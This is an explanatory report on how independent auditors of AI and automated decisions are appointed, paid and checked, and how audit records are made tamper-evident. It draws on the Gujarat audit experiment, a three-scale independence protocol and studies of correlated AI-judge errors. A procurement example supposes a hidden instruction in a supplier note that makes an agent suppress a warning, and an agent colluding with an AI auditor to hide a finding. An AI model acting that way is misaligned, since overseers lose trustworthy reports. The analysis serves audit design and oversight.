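In September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. New York has no such register. According to a summary on CalMatters of a 2026 version of the bill, the state can investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. The bill also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarises the bill as it stood in March, lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for reporting misconduct.

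The register therefore provides a check on auditors and lets the state punish dishonest ones. The summaries don't mention anyone routinely repeating audits, so the state would depend on an employee, a client or an outsider to notice a problem.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as "premature", according to Citizen Portal, because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors' work. A supporter compared registered auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements. New York's experience gives some support to the Chamber's objection, because an auditor with no ties to the vendor or employer can follow the city's rules exactly and still report a ratio of 1.00 when women do much worse than men in every job.

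## The Gujarat experiment: auditors who were randomly assigned and re-checked

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor, as New York's law allows. It did not involve AI, but it is useful here because it randomly assigned industrial plants to keep the usual system or switch to a more independent one. The two groups should otherwise have been alike, so a difference in their audits can be attributed to the system.

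*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment. Under the old system, each plant chose a private auditor and paid it directly. Under the new one, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and paid from a central pool, and a second party repeated some of their measurements. Later, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

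Auditors in the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though true emissions were usually higher than reported. Auditors in the new system were more truthful and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

### What the back-checks measured

The researchers used back-checks to tell who was lying. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised evaluations, explains that a second team visited a random subset of plants soon after the auditors' visits in 2009 and 2010. The researchers measured each auditor's accuracy by the difference between the two readings. Suppose the limit for dust from a chimney is 150 units. If the auditor reports 140 and the second team measures 210, the auditor's figure is 70 too low, and the plant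 has wrongly passed.

One gap like this proves little, because a chimney's emissions change from day to day. A plant could also run more cleanly while the auditor is there, which would make an honest auditor look dishonest. Organisations do behave differently when they are inspected. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. But plants in both groups could have cleaned up for a visit, so this doesn't easily explain why reports were so much more truthful under the new system.

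The second team also visited all the plants a year after the new system began. The auditors' reports could not have shown whether pollution fell, because the auditors' honesty had changed too. For example, a plant might emit 200 units while its auditor reports 140. If it then gets an honest auditor and cuts its emissions to 170 because it worries about the regulator, its reported pollution rises by 30 units even though its emissions have fallen by 30.

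A benefits agency could run into the same problem. If it replaces a lenient auditor with a strict one, its published error rate may rise even if its decisions improve that year.

### Which safeguard did the work

The experiment changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so it shows the effect of the whole package but not of any single part. Auditors may have become honest because plants could no longer replace them, or they might have become just as honest while still working for the plants, as long as they knew that someone might measure the same chimney the following week. Auditors were later paid for accuracy, which allows a comparison between earlier and later audits, but other things may have changed in the meantime.

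To measure the effects of random assignment and back-checks separately, researchers would need at least four groups of plants: one with each measure alone, one with both and one with neither. The combination might matter most, because an auditor on a fixed fee has no reason to please the plant's managers but still has little reason to measure the emissions if nobody checks his work.

Raji and colleagues review studies from other fields that are relevant to some parts of the experiment. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car. Testing stations that can sell drivers other services pass more cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. These studies suggest that how auditors are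 appointed and whether they get repeat business affect how lenient they are, even without open corruption.

Some evidence also supports checking auditors' work on its own. In the United States, companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but a public board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. Auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But most of the second group audited foreign companies, so the inspections may not explain the whole difference.

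Gujarat's regulator took part in the study from the beginning and approved the changes the researchers tested, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors. The experiment gives good grounds for combining random assignment with back-checks and separate payment, but much weaker grounds for using random assignment alone.

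### Back-checking an audit of decisions

The same method can test whether an auditor of AI-assisted decisions is independent in practice. Suppose an agency hires a firm to examine 2,000 benefit refusals, and the firm concludes that 3% were wrong.

Someone should first trace the auditor's appointment and payment: who drew up the shortlist, who signed the contract, what other work the firm sells to the agency and who can edit the report before publication. Raji and colleagues give two examples from hiring software of what this can reveal. Pymetrics helped its auditors frame their questions. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit, handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

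A second party, which neither the agency nor the firm pays, then draws 200 of the 2,000 cases at random. It should draw them only after the firm has submitted its verdicts, so that the firm can't take more care over those 200. The new reviewers judge the files without seeing what the firm decided. New York's State Comptroller checked the city's regulator in a similar way, by re-examining companies the regulator had already reviewed.

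Finally, the second party sorts the disagreements by direction. The table shows two invented firms.

| Verdicts on 200 refusals | Lenient firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both call the refusal right | 176 | 176 |
| Both call it wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second party calls it wrong | 18 | 11 |
| Only the firm calls it wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Error rate according to the firm | 3% | 6.5% |
| Error rate according to the second party | 11% | 7.5% |

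Both firms agree with the second party in 90% of cases, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them. But 18 of the lenient firm's 20 disagreements favour the agency. If two equally careful reviewers made only random slips, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that favourable to the agency would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The careless firm's split of 11 to 9 is what we would expect from random slips.

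Random mistakes don't always help and hurt the agency equally, though. Suppose the second party is always right, 20 of the 200 refusals are wrong, and the firm misjudges one file in ten regardless of its contents. The firm will miss 2 of the wrong refusals and object to 18 of the correct ones. Such carelessness makes the agency look worse than it is, so it can't explain a firm whose mistakes mostly help the agency.

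A firm that approves every refusal without opening the file will make all its mistakes in the agency's favour, even if it isn't trying to please the agency. Records of how long the firm had each file open might show whether it was lazy or trying to please. Claimants are no better off either way, and the agency should not rely on the 3% figure.

Auditors' reports can reveal suspicious patterns before anyone repeats the work. In Gujarat, suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Someone could check whether the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits similarly cluster just above 0.8, the four-fifths mark. A cluster would not prove that auditors had adjusted their figures, since vendors may have adjusted their tools to reach 0.8. Recalculating the ratios from the original applicant records would help distinguish between these explanations.

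### When there is no chimney to measure

The amount of dust a chimney emits doesn't depend on who measures it, and in Gujarat the auditor and the second team could compare it with the same legal limit. Parts of an AI audit also have a right answer, such as an impact ratio calculated from a fixed list of applicants, or whether the hours on a form match the recording of a phone call.

Medical necessity is different because honest physicians disagree about it. A back-check would therefore measure how much the first reviewer disagrees with the second, not how accurate the first one is. The second reviewer might simply be stricter.

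A third reviewer helps here. Suppose the second and third reviewers, both outsiders, disagree on 16 of the 200 cases. If those disagreements split 8 to 8, while the firm's disagreements with each outsider split about 18 to 2 in the agency's favour, the firm is unusual and its leniency needs explaining. If the outsiders' disagreements instead split 14 to 2, with the second reviewer finding more refusals wrong, that reviewer may just be severe. A third reviewer still wouldn't reveal a mistake that all three share.

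The firm may also have an innocent explanation, such as counting a refusal as wrong only if no reasonable caseworker could have made it. Both parties need to agree on the standard before anyone opens a file.

Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier for such decisions. If the bonus depends on agreeing with the second reviewer, an auditor does best by guessing what that reviewer will say, and loses money for a correct verdict that the reviewer doesn't share. The bonus could instead depend only on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the auditor noticed that the recording contradicted the form.

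Even honest audits may not improve decisions. The plants in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because the regulator could penalize them if a truthful report showed violations, but New York's hiring-audit law sets no minimum impact ratio to enforce.

### What proposals for AI audits have taken from this

Raji and colleagues draw on the Gujarat experiment. They favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the PCAOB. The board could discipline auditors, stop them selling other services to the companies they audit and decide whether to make them rotate. The evidence for rotation is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits overall, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a new lead partner took over.

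*Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious about payment. It says an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor may still hope for another contract. It lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, by a regulator-run fund, or through an industry levy. It recommends none of them yet because it finds little evidence about how well they work, though it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. It is reasonable to wait for more evidence before choosing between an insurer and a levy. But the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to keep auditees paying their auditors in the meantime, since the evidence against that arrangement is better than the evidence for most of the safeguards the paper endorses.

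Some of those safeguards would be hard to apply in a small industry. In other fields, an auditor that gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client may count as dependent on it. To stay below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size, and there are few leading AI companies. According to the proposal, a higher limit may be necessary. The proposal also includes waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction.

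Readers usually can't tell from an AI evaluation report who appointed the evaluators or who paid them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation of an AI system come with a short account of its context, including how the evaluators were selected and paid. They scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed each item. Selection and payment scored lowest, averaging 0.15. Three reports gave minimal information and the other 17 gave none. Many of the 20 came from the developers, so readers could guess who had paid, but the outside evaluators' reports also scored zero.

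### Who can withdraw the access

Auditors who are randomly assigned and paid from a public fund can still depend on the organization they audit for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside evaluators of AI models may avoid harsh findings because they need the developer's goodwill to test the next model.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They examined twelve evaluation projects concerning African languages, users or institutions. Where African teams designed the tests but ran them on resources that others controlled, independence was at most partial. Only two teams reached a high level of independence, and both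 controlled the design and the infrastructure.

This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result. The distinction is still useful when examining a particular audit. In a joint test of AI agents by several countries' AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. The published records show no sign that they ran the models themselves, and the scoring used the lead institute's tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over it. The records don't show whether Kenya chose this role.

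Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource if the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but count free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. An outcome auditor's access to case files should be judged the same way. The source of the auditor's salary matters less if the auditor can read the files only through the software supplier's portal and the supplier can close it after an awkward request.

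### The case for letting the auditee choose

Companies and agencies have good arguments for choosing their own auditors. A trained technician can test a chimney, but auditing a sepsis alert requires an understanding of medicine, statistics and the hospital's record system, and a randomly assigned auditor might understand only one of these. Raji and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and expertise, in which auditors who work with an organisation for longer know it better but may become more lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI systems. Many experts in the field also own shares in the companies, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors.

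An auditor invited by the organisation usually gets access sooner. Outsiders who study a company without its consent can face legal threats. Raji and colleagues mention that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. An invited auditor who already knows the database might report in a month, while an outsider would spend that month learning what the fields mean. If a hospital is deciding whether to switch off a faulty alert, the delay could harm patients.

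These arguments support choosing among qualified auditors, but the auditee doesn't have to make the final choice. A regulator could keep lists of auditors by specialty. If five firms were qualified to audit hospital software, it could remove any with a conflict of interest and pick one of the rest at random. The law could require the hospital to give that firm the same access as an auditor it had chosen itself. This works less well if only one firm is qualified, or if every qualified firm hopes to sell the hospital something else later.

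In those cases, the hospital could choose its auditor and a regulator could pay for back-checks. If the audit covers 1,000 cases and each takes two hours, repeating a random 100 adds 200 hours, or 10% of the original work. The hospital would keep the expertise and speed it wanted, and the auditor would not know in advance which 100 verdicts someone else would check. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that back-checks would be enough without the other changes, so the regulator should publish the direction of the errors and start appointing the auditor itself if the errors keep favouring the hospital.

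## A protocol that grades independence on three scales

Even an auditor whom a regulator picks at random and pays separately can miss the same faults as the system under audit, or rely on altered records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades these two risks as well as the auditor's appointment. The protocol is designed for audits of AI agents and audits carried out by them.

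The protocol grades each audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The *principal* grade depends on who controls the auditor. The *substrate* grade depends on which components the auditor shares with the auditee, such as the AI model, its training data, tools, safety filters and hosting. The *evidence* grade depends on who could have altered the records without detection.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
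|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness |
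| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared machine-learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested execution, or with a proof of which model ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor (3) who runs the auditee's AI model (0) on the auditee's account of events (0). The average is 1, but the overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor with the same model will miss what the auditee missed, and altered records can support any account. They add that New York City's hiring-audit law defines an independent auditor only by the principal.

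### The seven steps

| Step | What the auditor produces | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | A signed list of the systems, tools and access rights on both sides | Whether it matches the records of accounts, credentials and network gateways |
| 2. Control | A chart of who deploys, pays, hosts and instructs each party; the principal grade | Contracts, payments and declarations of interest |
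| 3. Substrate | The models, tools, filters and hosting in use on both sides; the substrate grade | Model identifiers and settings from the running system |
| 4. Evidence | The origin and scope of every record the opinion relies on; the evidence grade | A sample of the records, graded again; the exclusions, worked out again from the full population |
| 5. Probing | Results of simulated attacks and test scenarios | A sample of the tests, repeated; gaps in the list of threats |
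| 6. Opinion | A conclusion signed by a named person who could have withheld it | Whether that person had the authority, and that no AI issued the opinion |
| 7. Report | The opinion, all three grades, the share of records with a declared scope, and the auditor's error rates if known | Whether each conclusion leads back to a record |

If either side won't disclose its substrate, that grade can't exceed 1. The evidence grade is the lowest grade among the records the opinion relies on, so one editable spreadsheet can lower it to 1 even if every other record has an outside witness.

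In step 3, the auditor has to describe the software as it actually runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a case, documented by the researcher Taiko Toeda, in which a safety filter shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. An auditor who recorded only the filter's name and version would have graded it as if those rules were on.

Some of these checks are only as reliable as the paperwork. Contracts can show who paid the auditor, but they won't include an unwritten promise of more work next year.

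### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose an agency's reviewers miss 10% of wrong decisions and an outside auditor also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

where pA and pB are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0, a miss by one reviewer gives no information about the other. At ρ = 1, two reviewers with equal miss rates miss exactly the same faults, and the auditor adds nothing.

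With both miss rates at 0.10, the square root equals 0.09. If ρ is 0.44, the chance that both reviewers miss a wrong decision is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Out of 1,000 wrong decisions, the agency would miss 100, and the auditor would also miss about 50 of those, compared with 10 if their misses were unrelated.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. The effective number of reviewers is

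n ÷ (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.44, nine reviewers count as 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two, independent reviewers. The average of their nine verdicts varies as much as the average of two unrelated verdicts. Even a thousand reviewers would count as no more than 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3.

These formulas don't explain why reviewers miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering, in which a shared cause makes every reviewer miss some faults and the other misses happen independently. The share of misses with a common cause is the *beta factor*. At a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, the beta factor is about 0.46, so 4.6% of all faults would escape any number of similar reviewers. Adding one reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's would leave only 1%.

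Toeda reproduced the calculations from the published code and showed that another explanation fits the same two numbers. Some faults may be harder to spot than others. If so, more reviewers would keep finding more faults.

| Reviewers | Faults that escape all, if misses are unrelated | If they share a common cause | If some faults are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
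| 3 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | Almost none | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The last two columns are identical for one and two reviewers, so comparing two reviewers can't distinguish between the columns. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and now describe 4.6% as the highest floor the figures allow. The difference matters to an agency deciding whether to pay for a third reviewer. An auditor would have to give the same known faults to at least three reviewers to measure it.

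### Nine AI judges and 27 programs

Ghanem and Al-Bander took the correlation of 0.44 from a study of AI judges, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main test, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

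The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. In a separate test, in which the models chose the better of two answers to a question, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. In the main test, the panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation showed that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been unrelated. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. With unrelated errors, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

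The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, ten people gave the equivalent of four to six independent votes.

The study is weak evidence for the 5% figure. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a 10% miss rate, but the models in the study were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. At the models' average error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.391, two of them would both be wrong on about 19% of pairs, compared with 11% if their errors were unrelated. The models also classified sentences, which is much simpler than auditing a benefit refusal. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer to auditing "indicative, not established".

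People working separately also make the same mistakes. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested a method for making critical software safer, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. The method works well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

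Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and they accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly checked 28th program. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests.

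Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the failures had been unrelated, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

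Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and warned that the result might not extend to others. They rejected the assumption that separately developed programs always fail independently, but not the method itself. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. An auditor could have five models write the code that counts wrong refusals and get five programs with the same mistake. Even five flawless programs would give the wrong answer if they all used the agency's own flawed definition of a wrong refusal, as with a sepsis label taken from hospital bills.

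### How a record becomes tamper-evident

The evidence grade depends on techniques that build on one another. Ruth's form, which has "10" in the hours box, can illustrate them.

**Signing.** The agency's software calculates a hash of the form and signs that short code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the form is the one the agency signed. But the agency still has the secret key, so it could change the 10 to 30, sign the new version and discard the old one.

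**Chaining.** A *hash chain* links each record to the one before. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, every row of a log contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, calculated from the other two and the row's contents. If someone alters row 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in row 5,001. If someone deletes the row, the numbering has a gap. However, a person with full control of the database can recalculate every row from 5,000 onwards, and the new chain will pass both checks.

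**Hash trees.** To check a chain, an auditor must go through every row. A *hash tree* is faster to check because it combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. In a tree of 10,000 claims, an auditor can confirm that Ruth's form is included by using 14 other hashes, without seeing anyone else's file. A second kind of proof shows that a later tree only added records to an earlier one. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the development of these methods from linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. However, anyone who holds all the records can still build a new tree with a new root.

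**Outside witnesses.** The agency therefore has to give the root to someone else, perhaps every night. If it later changes Ruth's form, the altered tree won't match the witness's copy of the root. Another department in the agency would be a poor witness because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, people who rely on a log that the operator runs in-house still have to trust the operator. A witness also can't detect tampering that happened before the root arrived. If the agency sends the root at midnight, a caseworker could change the form before then without being detected, and a supplier could invent a risk score along with a matching log entry.

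**Attested execution.** To prevent such inventions, the supplier can run its software in a protected part of a processor. The processor issues a signed report that identifies the exact code and settings, and the key for signing records works only with that code. An auditor can then confirm that the approved software produced Ruth's score of 81. This gives the highest evidence grade, although an attacker who breaks the processor's protection can still forge records. It also doesn't show that the software was any good, since a score would pass this check even if the approved program had taken the wrong number from Ruth's form, as it would have here.

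| Technique | What it reveals | What can still escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes and deletions by the keyholder |
| Hash chain or tree | Edits and gaps in the existing log | A complete rewrite by whoever controls the log |
| Outside witness | Any rewrite after the witness has the root | Records invented or changed before then |
| Attested execution | Records that the approved software did not produce | Broken hardware, bad software, false inputs |

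None of these techniques reveals an event that nobody recorded, because every signature and hash remains valid if an action never enters the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals.

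This makes it easier to prove a fault than to rule one out. One authentic phone recording is enough to show that the clerk left out Ruth's bad weeks. To show that clerks left out nothing in 10,000 other calls, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any omission.

Privacy can conflict with all of this, since people don't want an agency to keep their medical histories forever. The log in *aiAuthZ* lets the operator erase old contents but keep their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain. Erasure would seriously limit an outcome audit, though, because the auditor could confirm that a recording of Ruth's call had existed but could no longer hear what she said.

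### Authentic records of half the population

A record can be authentic and still cover less than its reader thinks. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure, applied the protocol to the company's own records and found an example. Certisyn's software had made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses. Hillier had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might not have read the whole page. For 74 of these, it had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. The hash of what it read is correct, and a witness can vouch for it, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

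Ghanem and Al-Bander responded by requiring a declared scope, which Hillier had proposed, for every record that an opinion relies on. The scope must give a reason for each exclusion. A record without one can support conclusions only about the part observed.

Suppose Ruth's agency made 12,400 decisions last year, and its export tool stops after 10,000 rows. The auditor receives a signed, witnessed file of 10,000 decisions. If the tool sorts them by date, the file has nothing from the last weeks of the year, when staff may have been rushing to clear the backlog. A declared scope would have to say that the export was incomplete or that it excluded 2,400 decisions.

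The agency could also misstate the scope, so someone has to compare it with a count from another source, such as the number of decision letters the postal contractor sent. The protocol keeps scope separate from the evidence grade because a record's completeness doesn't determine how easily it can be altered.

Certisyn graded itself 2 for both principal and evidence. Hillier acknowledges that when a company assesses its own independence, the principal grade for that assessment is 0. Certisyn also has a commercial interest in the field and has disclosed patent claims on verification protocols that Hillier submitted to the body that sets internet standards. The truncated pages are still useful evidence because they count against the company's own records.

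### The procurement example

To illustrate the protocol, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an AI agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags anything suspicious. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note making the agent suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice naming a different payee, an operator rewriting the log, and the agent colluding with an AI auditor to hide a finding. The table shows the calculated chance that an audit would catch and report each fault after the agent had missed it.

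| Audit | Principal, substrate, evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, different software, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
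| Outside firm, different software, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different software, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated every figure from numbers they chose, without testing a procurement agent. They assumed that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm 90% and a regulator's auditor all of them. They also assumed that 90% of an auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's if both use the same model family. At a miss rate of 10%, an internal team using the agent's model family catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed and reports 60% of those, or 5.9% of the agent's misses. For an outside firm with different software, the assumed share of misses with a common cause is 5%, so the firm catches 85.9% of the agent's misses and reports 77.3%. The zeros for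 the rewritten log and secret coordination come from the assumption that nobody can detect these faults without tamper-evident records.

Other reasonable choices change the results considerably. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 5% share is the top of the range given for diverse electronics in an industrial safety standard, and doesn't come from any study of AI. If the outside firm's AI instead shares as many misses as different vendors' models appear to, the 77.3% falls to 45.8%.

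The 90% reporting rate for an outside firm looks high given what happened in Gujarat, where auditors whom the plants chose and paid routinely reported false readings. If the rate were 50%, the 77.3% would fall to 43%, and the outside firm would do worse than the internal team with the same technology.

Kohli's results also suggest that buying the auditor's model from a different company may achieve less than the protocol assumes. The protocol's assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.68 between an auditor and an auditee that use different versions of a model with shared tools, and 0.43 if they use different vendors. In Kohli's main test, pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's and Google's models. The comparison is inexact because Kohli's models had no shared tools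 or hosting, which could add common failures in a real audit.

The 5.9% also leaves out anything human auditors find themselves, because it covers only what a second AI agent contributes. An internal auditor who phones a supplier about two similar invoices, for example, might catch the duplicate immediately.

### False findings and provisional thresholds

The model has no term for false findings, so an auditor who objects to every invoice would score perfectly. In real audits, false findings do harm, and an extra check can even raise the error rate among approved payments. Suppose a first check approves 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong. A second check misses all 20 and mistakenly stops 100 good payments. Of the 900 that go through, 2.2% are wrong, up from 2.0%.

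Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this gap and ask auditors to publish their detection rate and false-finding rate together whenever someone has measured them. Certisyn's instrument raised no false alarms in 60 clean test cases. That is encouraging, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The protocol suggests minimum grades of 1 on every scale for low-risk systems and 2 for high-risk ones. For safety-critical systems, it suggests 3 for principal, 2 for substrate and 3 for evidence. It describes these thresholds as placeholders, and in its model an audit that meets the high-risk minimum can have a lower worst-case detection rate than one that fails it. An audit with a 2 on every scale has a 45.8% chance of catching the fault it is worst at detecting. The internal team with different software and attested records has a 51.6% chance by the same measure, but fails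 the high-risk minimum because of its principal grade. If one also counts records that a provider invents before sending them to a witness, the worst-case figure for the audit with three 2s drops to zero.

Taking the lowest grade is a rough rule too, because a 2 for substrate may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. It is still better than taking an average. The average overstated the model's worst-case detection rate in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, while the lowest grade overstated it in 27%. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing their assumptions with measurements by planting known faults in real agents. Until someone does so, a company can use the grades to find the weak points of an audit but not to predict how many faults it will catch.

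### A score that a person reads

Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a classifier that scores applications for a human decider needs only a conventional model audit. The software that gave Ruth's claim an 81 is such a classifier. Their position is reasonable because a full inventory of tools and access rights would be excessive for a formula that can't act by itself, and an attested processor would not have corrected her form. But a model audit doesn't cover what happens after the score, and the Dutch student-grant figures show how much can go wrong then. With some adjustment, the three scales can still help an outcome audit.

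The principal scale applies unchanged, since an auditor of refusals can depend on the agency as much as an auditor of agents can.

Most paper trails are weak on the evidence scale because the agency or its supplier could edit them. An auditor can easily get some protection by collecting the same record from two holders who have no reason to cooperate with each other. Ruth has her own copy of the refusal letter, so the agency can't change it unnoticed, and the auditor can check the agency's form against the call-centre contractor's recording.

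The substrate scale needs the most work because it lists only technical components. A person who repeats a check shares no AI model with the auditee and would get a 3, even if she worked from the same form as Ruth's caseworker. Ghanem and Al-Bander partly allow for this when they say that simple rule-based checkers inherit faults in any data route, and errors in any specification, that they share with the auditee. An outcome auditor should extend the inventory to the forms, data sources, instructions and definition of a wrong decision that both sides use.

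The Medicare Advantage audit shows why the overall grade can mislead. A government inspector appointed the physicians and had the insurers' files to work from, which would merit a 3 for principal and, on the technical definition, a 3 for substrate. But the insurers supplied the files and could have altered them, so the evidence and overall grades would both be about 1. An insurer's own team could get the same overall grade with 1s on all three scales, so readers need to see all three grades to distinguish the two audits.

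For decisions with a checkable answer, an auditor can also measure shared misses directly by planting errors. Suppose the agency's reviewers and an outside auditor each examine copies of the same 40 faulty files, and each misses the errors in 12. If their misses were unrelated, they would miss about 4 of the same files. If they both miss 9, the correlation between their misses is about 0.64, and they probably have more in common than an inventory of their software would show. Forty files give only a rough estimate, but the auditor can examine those 9 to find out what the two sides share.

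## Record-keeping under the EU AI Act, and audits that found records missing

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some records for high-risk systems. It divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If Ruth lived in the EU, the supplier of her risk score would be the provider and the benefits agency would be the deployer.

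These duties were to begin in August 2026 for listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and policing, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Logs and monitoring

| Duty | Who has it | Article |
|---|---|---|
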